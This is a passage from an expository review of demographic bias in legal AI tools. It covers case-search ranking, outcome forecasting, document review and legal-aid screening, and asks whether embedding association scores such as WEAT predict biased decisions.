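Retrieval can also make a chatbot's answers less stereotyped. In *The Other Side of the Coin*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models whether they agreed with 1,000 stereotyped statements, with and without retrieved web pages. GPT-4o mini agreed with 30% of the statements on its own and 23% after either a keyword search or a vector search. The smallest model, which is weaker than GPT-4o mini, agreed with 2% on its own, 41% after a keyword search and 57% after a vector search. All seven models are now old,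 but the contrast suggests that the effect of skewed search results depends heavily on the model using them.

### What could weaken the effect in legal research

Many legal queries contain no name or group term to swap. The public defenders who tested the New Jersey tool mostly searched for rules and arguments, with queries like "standard for ordering passenger out of a car". A descriptor in a passage could still affect whether the search finds it, but Stammbach and colleagues found that few of the results that lawyers marked as relevant were paragraphs setting out the facts, where most descriptions of people appear. Surnames are not limited to those paragraphs, since judges use them throughout their reasoning.

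A single name affects the embedding of a long passage less than that of a short one. But most tools embed each paragraph of a judgment separately, so a long judgment gives less protection than its length might suggest.

Many tools also combine vectors with keyword matching. Suppose a tool gives the two scores equal weight, and the case from the earlier example has the same combined score of 0.712. A descriptor that isn't in the query has little effect on the keyword score, so a loss of 0.010 in the vector score lowers the combined score by 0.005. The case scores 0.707 and stays on the first page. If the lawyer types the group term, keyword matching will favour judgments that contain that exact word, and the effect could grow.

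The lawyer can also find the case through citations. A lawyer who opens one good result will usually look up the authorities it cites and check which later cases cite it, so a missing precedent may turn up within minutes. Recent or seldom-cited decisions are harder to find this way.

Running several searches also helps, but a word that lowers the judgment's score in one search may lower it in all of them. If each search has a 10% chance of missing the case, three independent searches have a 0.1% chance of all missing it. If the same word lowers the score in all three, that chance is much higher.

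Case search already misses a great deal. On the public version of the New Jersey test, the best off-the-shelf model put only 37% of the relevant paragraphs in its top five. Lawyers who know this will not rely on a single search. Frequent misses also make bias harder to notice, since a precedent missed because of a surname looks the same as one missed for any other reason.

Stammbach and colleagues removed the parties' identifying details from that test, and the eight models they compared ranked in the same order as before. This supports using the benchmark to compare models, but it doesn't show that names have no effect, because a model's average score can stay the same while some passages move up in the search results and others move down.

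### When a group term ought to change the ranking

*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of language models on court work, defines demographic bias as a change in output when someone alters only a "legally irrelevant" attribute, such as gender or nationality. Deciding what is legally irrelevant is difficult because it depends on the legal question as well as the facts. A driver's ethnicity should not affect which cases a search ranks first if the issue is how long the police may prolong a traffic stop. But if the driver claims that the police stopped him because he is Hispanic, cases about ethnic profiling should rank near the top.

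Chen and colleagues make the same exception for web searches about pregnancy or ovarian cancer, where documents about women ought to rank higher. Legal examples include asylum claims based on gender, pregnancy discrimination, and custody disputes over Native American children, to which special federal rules apply. A tool that ignored group terms would be worse at all of these. A tool that treated surnames as noise would also be worse, because lawyers use surnames to identify cases. For example, one of the New Jersey queries was whether *State v. Pena-Flores* was still good law.

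Even when the group matters, the ranking can give it too much weight. A lawyer who objects that a prosecutor removed Hispanic jurors because of their ethnicity will want *Hernandez v. New York*, which concerned Latino jurors. But the lawyer also needs *Batson v. Kentucky*, the leading case on the subject, which concerned Black jurors. A search that pushed *Batson* off the first page because it involved a different group would give that difference more weight than the law does. The ranking should treat two cases differently because of the descriptor only if a court would.

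Current search tools probably can't reliably distinguish cases by the parties' roles. Zhao and colleagues found that searches of Canadian case law returned passages on the right topic that differed from the query in legal issue, procedural stage or the roles of the parties. A query about a former partner who kept entering the user's home returned a passage about violence and threats between partners in an apartment building, which didn't discuss entry. A tool that mixes up the parties' roles might return cases about female victims for a search about a female defendant.

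### Evidence from case law itself

No published audit appears to have tested whether changing names or group terms in judgments, or in queries for judgments, affects how a search tool ranks cases. The closest test on real court files is of software that checks the paperwork in debt cases. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that the software's accuracy differed by less than one percentage point when researchers swapped defendants' names in 155 cases.

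*Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines whether different search results lead to different decisions. The researchers, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, asked criminal-law students to act as judges and sentence four offenders after reading six past cases for each. For the robbery, students who saw a balanced set of cases gave an average of 37.1 months, while those who saw a harsher set gave 49.6. Harsher sets also led to longer sentences for rape and murder, but not for injury. Search results can evidently influence a sentence, at least among students. But the researchers chose sets that differed sharply in severity, and swapping a name would rarely change the results so much.

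Zhang, Ai and colleagues (2024) studied a question closer to stereotypes in *Gender Biased Legal Case Retrieval System on Users' Decision Process*. They gave 72 participants, also law students, the same past cases with the defendants' genders edited. Some participants saw a set in which men had received the lighter sentences, some saw one in which women had, and some saw a balanced set. Which set participants saw had no statistically significant effect on the sentences they gave to a male or female defendant.

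Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers of case-search tools don't need to worry about gender bias in the results. That conclusion is too strong for a study with only 11 to 13 people in each group. In the arson case, sentences averaged about 38 months and varied by about nine months between participants. By a rough calculation, an experiment of that size would miss a real difference of five months about three times out of four.

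## Outcome prediction and document triage

Lawyers who use case search still read the cases and draw their own conclusions. Other tools give them a conclusion, such as that a judge granted a motion, that an appeal will probably fail, or that 40,000 emails aren't worth reading. These are different tasks, though people often call them all "prediction", and evidence about one is weak evidence about another.

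An extraction tool finds outcomes that documents already state, so anyone can check it by reading the same documents. People can check a forecasting tool only after the court decides, and even an accurate forecast may predict an unfair decision. A triage tool ranks documents or applicants by importance, and its mistakes are the hardest to notice because people mostly check what it ranks near the top.

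### How a classifier can use a surname

Developers can build all of these tools with a classifier. A simple type, logistic regression, multiplies each entry of a document's vector *x* by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

P(granted) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Here *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts both until the probabilities fit documents whose outcomes people have already recorded.

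To see where group membership comes in, imagine a line from the average vector of one group's surnames to the average vector of another's. Let *g* be a vector of length 1 that points along this line. Every document's vector then splits into a part along *g* and a remainder *r*, so the total becomes:

w · x + b = (w · r + b) + (w · g)(x · g)

The term x · g measures how far the document leans towards one group's names, and w · g measures how much the classifier uses that lean. If w · g is zero, the lean has no effect on the classifier's output.

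Training can give w · g some other value because of the recorded outcomes. If one group's motions failed more often, and the rest of the text doesn't fully explain why, the surname helps predict the result and gets some weight. Training can also give surnames weight when both groups won equally often. To recognise success, the classifier gives a high weight to the direction from "denied" to "granted". Matthews and colleagues found that Hispanic surnames lie closer to the "deny" end of roughly that direction than European surnames do, so the same weight would slightly lower the score of a document that contains a Hispanic surname. Training can correct for this when there are plenty of examples from both groups, but may not when there are few.

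A surname's effect on the predicted outcome depends heavily on how clear the rest of the document is. Suppose the surname raises the log-odds of a win by 0.2 for one group and lowers them by 0.2 for another. If the order plainly states that the judge granted the motion, the rest of the text might contribute 4, which gives probabilities of 98.5% and 97.8%. If the wording is unclear and contributes 0, the probabilities are 55% and 45%. A tool that counts anything above 50% as a win would then record a win for a party from the first group and a loss for a party from the second.

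Deleting the surnames would only partly help. Words such as "interpreter" and "visa", or the name of a neighbourhood, may also lie along *g*, and some of them will matter to the case.

### Finding out who won

Extraction should therefore be fairly safe when judges write plainly. Suppose a tool misses ten more of every hundred granted motions in one group than in the other, purely because of surnames. If the two groups' documents are otherwise alike, at least ten of every hundred granted motions must be worded unclearly enough for a surname to change the tool's answer.

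An order may be unclear because the judge granted a motion in part or ruled on several motions in one paragraph. The tool may also have to work out whose motion it was by linking "her motion" to the right person. Matthews and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that this step, called coreference resolution, is especially prone to bias, because their vectors associated men's first names so strongly with careers and women's with family. In a dispute between a surgeon and her husband, for instance, software might take "he" to mean the surgeon and record the husband's win as hers.

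The best evidence on extraction, from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, is reassuring. The accuracy of the paper's debt-case software hardly changed when researchers swapped defendants' names. They used names typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic and white women and men, and the largest difference was between women and men. The software looks for facts such as the date of the last payment in files that average about 55 pages. It finds the 4 or 10 most relevant pages with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, one of the models in Dutta's test of crime reports, and a language model then answers using quotations from those pages.

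They think the factual questions and the quotations left little room for bias. The task was also easier than searching case law, since a small change in ranking rarely matters when the software fetches 10 pages out of 55. And they changed only the names, although an address or a pattern of spending can also indicate someone's race.

### A settlement based on the wrong rate

A motion tool adds up thousands of extracted outcomes, and Matthews and colleagues expect bias to be particularly harmful in tools like this, where users see totals instead of the text. Their hypothetical has no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose two groups of litigants have equal success, but the tool finds 90% of one group's wins and 80% of the other's. Suppose also that it never mistakes a denied motion for a granted one, and that it counts a motion as unsuccessful if it can't find a win.

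| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Motions filed | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Motions won | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wins the tool finds | 900 | 800 |
| Success rate the tool reports | 36% | 32% |
| True success rate | 40% | 40% |

Lawyers look up courts and judges, not surnames, so the rate they see will combine the two groups' rates. If Group B files 80% of a court's motions, the tool will report 0.8 × 32% + 0.2 × 36% = 32.8%. If Group A files 80%, it will report 35.2%.

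Suppose a client is considering a motion that costs $5,000 to file. It will bring in $100,000 if the judge grants it and nothing otherwise. The other side offers $29,000 to settle.

- At the true rate, the motion is worth 0.40 × $100,000 − $5,000 = $35,000, so the client should refuse.
- At 35.2%, it seems to be worth $30,200, and the client still refuses.
- At 32.8%, it seems to be worth $27,800, and the client accepts.

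The client in Group B's court gives up $6,000 on average by settling, whichever group the client belongs to. But if the offer were $33,000, clients in both courts would settle for too little, and if it were $25,000, neither would settle. The difference between the courts changes the advice only for offers between $27,800 and $30,200. The wins that the tool misses in both courts change the advice for offers between $30,200 and $35,000, a range twice as wide. In this example, making the tool more accurate for everyone would prevent more bad settlements than closing the gap between the groups.

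The reported rate also depends on how the tool handles motions it can't classify. If it left them out instead of counting them as unsuccessful, and found 80% of Group B's losses as well as 80% of its wins, it would report the correct rate, 800 / (800 + 1,200) = 40%. Errors can also cancel out. If the tool missed 200 of Group B's wins but mistook 200 of its losses for wins, it would still report 40%, even though it got 400 outcomes wrong.

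An auditor should therefore compare the tool with human readers on each motion as well as on the totals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 90% and 80%, the auditor would need about 200 granted motions from each group. If 40% of motions are granted, that means reading about 500 motions from each group.

### Forecasting a court's decision

In *FairLex*, Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022) ran the first broad test of whether forecasting tools work equally well for different groups. It covers courts in four jurisdictions (the Council of Europe, the United States, Switzerland and China) and five attributes (gender, age, region, language and area of law). They tested finished classifiers instead of word vectors because they thought biased vectors might not affect how anyone is treated.

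They scored small BERT-type models by macro-F1. An F1 score combines the share of the model's predictions of an outcome that were right with the share of the real instances of that outcome that it found. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for all the possible outcomes, so that common ones don't dominate. A perfect score is 100. The table shows some of the results from ordinary training.

| Court and task | Groups | Macro-F1 |
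|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights: which rights did the state violate? | Cases against Central and Eastern European states / other states | 70.2 / 48.7 |
| Same | Female / male applicants | 60.6 / 54.4 |
| Swiss Federal Supreme Court: did the court approve the request? | Criminal law / public law | 83.4 / 56.9 |
| Same | Decisions in French / Italian | 70.6 / 65.2 |
| Chinese criminal courts: how long was the sentence? | Male / female defendants | 60.3 / 60.1 |

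A shortage of examples doesn't explain these gaps well. Women made up about a quarter of the European applicants whose gender the researchers could identify, yet the model did better on their cases. In China, women were 8% of defendants, and there was almost no gap. Across ten comparisons, the group with the fewest examples had the worst score in only four. Some gaps may come from the law itself, since Swiss criminal decisions are apparently easier to predict because they are more uniform than others.

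Macro-F1 also doesn't show who benefits from the errors. A model could score badly on men's cases because it predicts too many violations or too few. El Kacemi and colleagues, who mainly aim to reduce bias in a model for the same European court, instead compare how often the model gives a positive prediction for each group. Their main measure is the absolute difference between these rates, so it doesn't show which group gets more positive predictions. They assign cases to groups by keywords such as "Roma", "Kurdish" and "refugee", and those cases may involve different events from the rest. If states violated refugees' rights more often, even a perfectly accurate model would show a gap on this measure.

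Chalkidis and colleagues also tried four training methods meant to reduce gaps between groups. One, group DRO, gives extra weight to whichever groups the model is doing worst on. For the three Swiss languages, the spread between the groups' scores (their standard deviation) fell from 2.1 to 0.6, and the average rose from 67.8 to 70.5. For areas of Swiss law, the spread fell from 9.6 to 5.6, but the average dropped from 69.4 to 57.5, and even the worst-off area did worse than before.

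Another method, adversarial removal, trains a second classifier to guess the group from the document's vector and penalises the main model whenever the guess is correct. When the task was to identify the topic of US Supreme Court opinions, this method halved the spread in scores between liberal and conservative decisions, but it also cut the average score from 78.1 to 41.0. No method reliably closed the gaps, and anyone who reports a smaller gap should also report how each group's score changed.

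FairLex is now mainly of historical interest, because its models are far weaker than current ones. It also has no data on race, so it can't show whether the surname associations in US opinions affect forecasts. Its task was easier than forecasting a live case, because the facts it used come from published decisions, which judges write once they know the result.

### Changing one fact about a person

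When a study compares real groups, their cases may also differ in other ways. A counterfactual swap avoids this problem by changing one detail of a case and keeping the rest the same. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) used swaps to build a dataset called JudiFair from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They varied 65 attributes one at a time, such as the defendant's gender, the victim's wealth or the judge's age, which produced 177,100 versions of the facts. They left out cases where the detail was legally relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case, and prompted 16 language models to act as the judge.

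The study used three measures. Inconsistency is the share of judgments in which changing the detail changes the model's predicted sentence. Bias is a systematic change in one direction, such as longer sentences for women. Imbalanced inaccuracy means that the model's predictions are further from the real sentences for one group than for another. For example, if the real sentence was 150 months, a model that predicts 100 months for a man and 200 for a woman is biased, but its error is 50 months for both. A model that predicts 150 for the man and 200 for the woman is biased and less accurate for women.

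At the least random setting, most models changed between 8% and 22% of their sentences, and two changed more than half. These models can give different answers to exactly the same question, which makes inconsistency hard to interpret and presumably explains why it ranged from 28% to 84% at a more random setting.

The bias measure is more informative. For each detail, the researchers fitted this equation:

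ln(sentence + 1) = α × (1 if the detail has the new value, otherwise 0) + a constant for each case

The constant accounts for everything else about the case, so α measures only the effect of the detail. For instance, an α of 0.108 means the sentence is about 11% longer (e^0.108 − 1 ≈ 0.11). The researchers made 96 such comparisons for each model, and about ten should pass their 10% significance threshold by chance. For 14 of the 15 models tested at the least random setting, between 19 and 39 comparisons passed.

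The direction of the gender effect varied by model. Gemini Flash 1.5 and the smaller of two Qwen2.5 models gave women sentences about 11% longer than men's, which would add four months to a three-year sentence. GLM 4, Phi 4 and the larger Qwen2.5 model gave women sentences 3% to 4% shorter. Hu and colleagues write that the models generally treated women more leniently, as earlier research found people do, but their detailed results show the opposite for at least five models.

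Other results don't fit familiar stereotypes either. Five models gave defendants from ethnic minorities sentences 6% to 13% shorter than those for defendants from China's Han majority. At least eight gave penniless defendants shorter sentences than defendants with a million in savings. One model, LFM 7B, cut the sentence by 40% when the *judge* was penniless. No obvious stereotype would explain this, which suggests that some of the effects are erratic responses to irrelevant text.

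These effects are small compared with the models' ordinary errors, which averaged about 65 months per prison sentence. Errors that large would make the models unfit for sentencing people even if they treated every group alike. Most of the models were small, and all are now old. Newer models in the sample were no fairer than older ones, but that is weak evidence about the much stronger models that lawyers can use today.

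In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models on a question an ordinary person might ask a chatbot. They described a Czech couple's divorce and asked how the parents should divide their time with the children. In each version, one parent had one of nine problems, such as depression, heavy drinking or violence towards the other parent. The parents were called either Adam and Eve or Parent1 and Parent2. Running each version 20 times on each of four models gave 2,494 usable answers.

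The table shows the average percentage of time that went to the parent with the problem.

| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 | Effect of the names (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3 | 48.9 | 31.7 | 34.5 | 15 |
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4 | 35.4 | 32.8 | 31.8 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5 | 33.0 | 27.3 | 30.2 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7 | 40.7 | 38.5 | 41.6 | 0 |

The neutral labels matter because the parents' circumstances differ in the story. Eve, or Parent2, took parental leave and earns less, which might justify giving her more time. To account for this, the last column shows the gap between Eve and Adam minus the gap between Parent2 and Parent1. Harašta and colleagues do not report this subtraction. It removes the whole difference for Llama 3.3, but not for the other models.

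Much of the result for Claude Haiku 4.5 comes from implausible answers. When the parent had repeatedly hurt the children, the model gave Adam an 8% share of the time, Parent2 3% and Eve 67%. When the parent had been violent to the other parent, Parent2 got 30% and Eve 68%. The model may sometimes have reversed sensible answers by putting the other parent's share first. That is only a guess, and the researchers generally did not keep the full answers that would have settled it. The model did not always favour Eve. When the problem was injecting drugs, she got 5% and Adam 19%.

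The study is preliminary and reports no significance tests. It also used a single story, so the 20 repetitions show how much a model's answers vary but not what it would predict for other families. The forecasts could still harm fathers. A father who is told to expect a third of the time may agree to that, even if a court would have given him half. The forecasts might be accurate, since Czech courts gave mothers sole custody in 64.5% of cases in 2024. But that figure was 86.6% in 2012, so a model trained on older cases would predict too little time for fathers.

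Both studies measured the models' outputs but didn't examine embeddings, so they don't show whether associations like those in judicial opinions caused the differences. The training text, later fine-tuning and the wording of the question could all have contributed.

### Ranking documents for disclosure

In a lawsuit, each side usually has to give the other the relevant documents in its possession, a process called disclosure in England and discovery in the United States. Using software to rank the documents for this process is called technology-assisted review. In one common version, continuous active learning, the lawyers label the documents at the top of each ranking, and the software retrains on all the labels so far and ranks the remaining documents again. The lawyers continue until they decide they have found enough relevant documents.

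The early labels influence which documents the lawyers see next. Suppose a company is looking for emails about harassment, and 200 are relevant, half of them about employees with Hispanic surnames. By chance, the first batch contains ten relevant emails, and only one is about an employee with a Hispanic surname. The classifier may then give some weight to the names, so that the next batch contains mostly emails like the other nine. The lawyers correctly mark these as relevant, and the new labels strengthen the pattern.

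The loop can also correct an early imbalance. As the emails about the other employees run out, those about Hispanic employees move up the ranking, and each one that the lawyers label helps the classifier find more. The imbalance therefore does the most harm if the lawyers stop too soon. If they stop after finding 160 of the 200 emails, they have found 80% overall, but that might be 95 of the 100 about other employees and 65 of the 100 about Hispanic employees. An employee with a Hispanic surname who is suing the company could lose important evidence, and the overall figure would not show this.

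*Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015) also points out that the two sides are opponents, so the reviewers may have little incentive to search as well as they can. The company's lawyers do the searching, and they are unlikely to mind missing an email that helps the employee.

Published tests of this software usually report recall, the share of relevant documents it finds, and precision, the share of the documents it selects that are relevant. For example, *FOMO* (2021) trained a classifier to detect microaggressions, which are subtle slights against members of a group. On statements outside its training data, recall was 75% and precision 85%. A recall of 75% could mean that the classifier finds 75% of the slights against every group, or 95% of those against one group and 55% of an equal number against another. To find out which, researchers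 would have to label the target of each statement and calculate recall for each group.

No published study appears to have made that comparison for technology-assisted review in lawsuits. The closest discussion concerns government records, which officials check for sensitive material before release. *The FACTS of Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* (2019) warns that a classifier might wrongly learn to link an ethnic group with terrorism, which could lead officials to withhold a disproportionate number of documents about that group. It does not measure this problem but raises it for future research. Lawyers can now also use generative AI for document review in lawsuits, which *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) compares with the older methods, so a fairness test would have to cover both.

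### Screening applicants for legal aid

Mistakes in legal-aid screening affect people more directly. According to the Pro Bono Institute's *AI and Technology Help Bridge Access to Justice*, US legal services organisations turn away about half of the eligible people who apply. Applicants may wait on the phone for hours to find out whether they qualify. Stanford Law School describes a proposed chatbot that would interview people with housing problems, apply a legal-aid office's criteria and write a summary for the staff. People it wrongly screened out would effectively have no access to justice.

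*Getting in the Door* (Steenhuis and Westermann, 2024) describes a working pilot for tenants in Missouri. Ordinary code first checks fixed requirements such as location. The tenant then describes the problem, and a language model compares the description with the written rules of the local legal-aid programme. The tenant gets either a follow-up question, up to ten times, or an answer that they probably do or probably don't qualify. Tenants also get the programme's phone number and a warning that the answer may be wrong, so a mistaken refusal need not be final, although some people will give up at that point.

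The researchers tested eight models on 16 invented problems under three programmes' rules, which gave 384 answers. The models wrongly refused an applicant 3 times, wrongly accepted one 49 times and asked an unnecessary question 83 times. Wrong acceptances and unnecessary questions are better than wrong refusals in a tool that people use before a full interview, because a tenant who is wrongly refused may lose their home, whereas staff need only make a phone call after a wrong acceptance.

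These figures don't show whether the tool treats groups equally. The descriptions did not vary by race or gender, and even if they had, three wrong refusals would be too few to compare. The pilot asks tenants to leave out identifying details, which should keep most names away from the model. But a description can still reveal that the writer is a mother, an immigrant or someone who struggles with written English. The researchers produced the test problems with ChatGPT and then edited them, so the problems may have been clearer than a worried tenant's messages.

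Missed follow-up questions could be a bigger problem than stereotypes. A legal-aid lawyer reviewed 11 simulated conversations and found that in 63% the model left out a question that would have improved the result. Its responses also didn't reflect how serious a flimsy door or lock can be. Tenants who don't know which facts matter may not mention them unless asked, and so may seem to have a weak case. If people with less education or less English leave out more, the tool will serve them worse.

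Interest in these tools is growing faster than the evidence about their fairness. RAILS (2026), a network of people working on AI in legal services, announced a report on AI screening by its fellow Heidi Behnke. The report draws on published research and 27 interviews with legal-aid leaders and technology experts. Interviews can show what offices want from the tools and what worries them, but not how often a tool refuses similar applicants from different groups. Almost no published studies seem to test this, apart from a Chilean experiment with surnames that includes a legal-aid task.

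## Whether biased associations predict biased decisions

Critics of legal software often argue that if a tool's vectors contain a stereotype, its decisions will be skewed in the same direction. In the hypothetical motion tool, Hispanic surnames lie closer to "denied", so if the critics are right, the tool will miss more of the motions that people with those surnames won. Researchers call this the bias transfer hypothesis, a name that *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) credits to Steed and colleagues.

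The argument is incomplete, because a surname's effect on the log-odds of "granted" also depends on the classifier's weights. Suppose a surname moves the document's vector by 0.5 towards one group's names. If the classifier's weight on that direction is −0.4, the log-odds fall by 0.2. If the weight is 0, they don't change, and if it is 0.4, they rise by 0.2. Two tools with identical vectors, and so identical WEAT scores, could therefore shift the log-odds in opposite directions for the same surname.

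A WEAT score might still be a useful predictor if training usually produces weights that follow the stereotype. Researchers need experiments to find out whether it does.

### Making the vectors more and less biased

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, ran the best-known test. They knew of no earlier study that had confirmed the link, although many researchers were trying to make applications fairer by changing word vectors. Their method had five steps:

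1. Train word vectors on Wikipedia or on tweets, using either word2vec or fastText, a similar program that also learns vectors for fragments of words.
2. Compute a WEAT effect size, such as how much more closely male words than female words lie to career words.
3. Train an application on those vectors, keeping the vectors fixed, and measure the gap between groups in its precision and recall.
4. Make the vectors less stereotyped, or more so, and repeat the two measurements.
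5. Calculate the correlation between the WEAT scores and the gaps.

They changed the vectors in two ways. The first was to remove sentences from the training text, up to 5% of it. Removing sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" weakens the stereotype, and removing the same sentences about men strengthens it. The second was to run an algorithm called Attract-Repel on the finished vectors. To weaken the stereotype, it pushes "she" away from "housekeeper" and pulls "he" towards it.

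One application was coreference resolution, which works out whom a pronoun refers to. The researchers tested it on WinoBias, a set of sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", in versions that do and don't fit job stereotypes. The other was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets.

For coreference, there was a moderate positive correlation with word2vec, in both precision and recall, but none with fastText. English hate speech showed no overall correlation, but this hid two opposite trends in recall. The recall gap tended to grow with the WEAT score when the researchers used Attract-Repel and to shrink when they removed sentences. In Spanish, there was never a positive correlation for bias concerning women. There was one for bias concerning migrants, but only under one narrow set of conditions, and the researchers attributed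 it to noise.

Across hundreds of trained models, a lower WEAT score did not reliably mean a fairer application. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still consider WEAT a good way to describe bias in human writing, but they advise developers to test the application itself.

With their unaltered English vectors, the direction of the detector's gender gap depended on the embedding method. With fastText, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women. With word2vec, trained on the same tweets, it was 4 points lower, so no one could have predicted the direction of the gap from the tweets alone.

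The Spanish results are weaker evidence than the English ones because they rest on fewer data points. The study also tested only static embeddings, though Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues thought more complicated models were unlikely to show a clearer link.

### Whether both scores measured the same bias

A weak correlation is unsurprising if the two scores measure different stereotypes. One of the WEAT tests in that study compares mathematics with the arts, while WinoBias covers jobs. Vectors could link women with poetry without causing errors on sentences about female physicians.

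Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, therefore repeated the English experiments with word lists taken from the applications' test data. For WinoBias, the lists contained its job titles and the words "he", "him", "she" and "her". Katô and Miyao produced 45 sets of vectors with different amounts of bias and added a test of racial bias in hate speech detection. The table shows the range of correlations between WEAT and the gaps in the applications' performance.

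| Application | Standard WEAT lists | Matched lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech detection | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.23 to 0.33 |

For coreference, matching the lists raised the correlation from almost none to very strong, even with fastText. Part of the increase comes from the experiment's design, because Katô and Miyao also used the matched lists, with similar words added, to choose which vectors to alter. Moving "physician" towards "she" lowers the WEAT score and also makes it easier for the software to connect the two words. The result is good evidence that changing an association can change a decision that depends directly on it, but it doesn't show that an auditor who scored several finished tools would find a correlation of 0.9.

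A WEAT score of zero does not guarantee fairness either. When the score was zero on the matched lists, the coreference software still had an F1 score about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences than on the others.

Matching made little difference for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a hateful word doesn't necessarily make a tweet hateful, so the classifier has to consider much more than the words on the lists. WinoBias only tests which of two job titles a pronoun refers to, which is close to what WEAT measures. The motion tool might have to do both kinds of task. Linking "her motion" to the right party resembles WinoBias, while classifying a whole order as granting or denying a motion is more like detecting hate speech.

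In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) tested whether biased associations predict biased output in 19 ready-made contextual models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. They compared association scores for gender, race and religion with bias in toxicity detectors and in generated text. For toxicity and sentiment (how positive or negative a text is), the correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.73.

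Cao and colleagues also tried to correct the mismatches. One of their association scores, CEAT, adapts WEAT for contextual models and used pleasant and unpleasant words. When they replaced these with words typical of toxic and non-toxic comments, the correlation between gender bias in the score and in the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. But that was the highest of twelve correlations with the new list, most of which were not statistically significant. In a separate test of racial stereotypes, limiting both measures to the same four groups moved the correlation only from −0.18 to 0.08. They conclude that the scores don't necessarily correlate even after such corrections.

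The application measures partly explain the weak correlation. When the researchers raised GPT-2's temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, the share of negative sentences it generated rose from 4.6% to 15.6%. A measure this sensitive to a setting will correlate poorly with other measures unless everyone fixes the setting first. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) also found that many association measures were incompatible with one another, and it found no correlation between association measures and unfair allocations in applications.

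### What a fair-looking tool can still contain

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) made applications less biased by changing the training data, then checked how this affected the vectors. In one task, RoBERTa, a BERT-type model, identified people's occupations from their biographies.

Of the two association measures, CEAT hardly distinguished the versions of the occupation model, with values from 0.22 to 0.29. Compression, which measures how easily a second classifier can learn to predict a person's gender from the vectors, ranged from 1.70 to 8.52. It also correlated better than CEAT with bias in the applications, so association scores' poor record of predicting biased decisions may be partly due to WEAT and its descendants, such as CEAT.

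One version of the model looked much fairer than it was. To make it, the researchers discarded biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of women and men. The original model differed between women and men in how often it identified their occupation correctly, and this gap had a correlation of 0.76 with the share of women in the occupation. Balancing the data cut the correlation to 0.32, but gender was still almost as easy to extract from the vectors as before. When the researchers retrained only the final classification layer, the correlation rose to 0.70.

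This matters to a law firm that buys a fine-tuned model and trains its own classifier on top. Even if the supplier tested the original tool honestly and found little bias, the firm's version may behave differently. Measuring bias in the model's vectors can reveal a risk that testing the supplier's outputs would miss.

How well compression predicts biased decisions depends on the text used to measure it. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) found that compression in the occupation models accounted for 57% of the variation in one kind of application bias when measured on the biographies (r² = 0.567), but only about 3% when measured on WinoBias sentences (r² = 0.025). Scores from general test sentences may therefore be a poor guide to bias in a tool that reads custody judgments.

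They also showed that an application measure can reverse when the test data changes. On the original test data, the gap in precision between women and men had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of women in an occupation. For the same model, the correlation was −0.89 on test data with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. So a study that finds no link between associations and decisions may have used a poor measure of either one.

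### Evidence that bias carries over

Sivakumar and colleagues at Apple avoided mismatched measures by using the same measure in both of their tests. They gave four language models WinoBias sentences and asked which occupation the pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated how much more often each model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They determined the model's choice first by comparing the probabilities it gave to the two possible continuations, and then by asking it a multiple-choice question.

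The two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. If a model connected "he" with carpenters before prompting, it still did so afterwards. The correlation stayed at 0.90 or higher when the researchers put up to 100 worked examples in Llama 3 8B's prompt, including examples that contradicted the stereotypes. On questions about other characteristics, the correlations ranged from at least 0.42 for nationality to at least 0.99 for socioeconomic status.

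These figures are less relevant to legal embeddings than they seem. Both measurements come from a model's answers to the same sort of question, so the study shows that the model answers in mostly the same way when the format changes. It doesn't test whether a WEAT score predicts a decision. The correlation also compares occupations within one model, so it can't show that more stereotyped models make more biased decisions.

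The correlation can also be high when bias falls sharply. If prompting halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would be exactly 1. Something similar happened with Llama 3 70B, whose average bias fell from 22 percentage points to 10. The researchers make no claim about causes.

Changing an association and checking whether the decision changes too is a better test of cause and effect. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) reports that altering gender bias in the input vectors of an older type of language model also altered bias in its later behaviour. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues did something similar with three newer models and tested them on decisions about money and work.

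The researchers started with questions like "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. Llama 3.1 gave the stereotypical answer an average probability of 78% and the other answer 22%, a gap of 56 points. They trained the model to make the two probabilities more equal, which reduced the gap to 6 points. They then used the original and retrained models to predict people's employment, income and credit risk from ordinary records.

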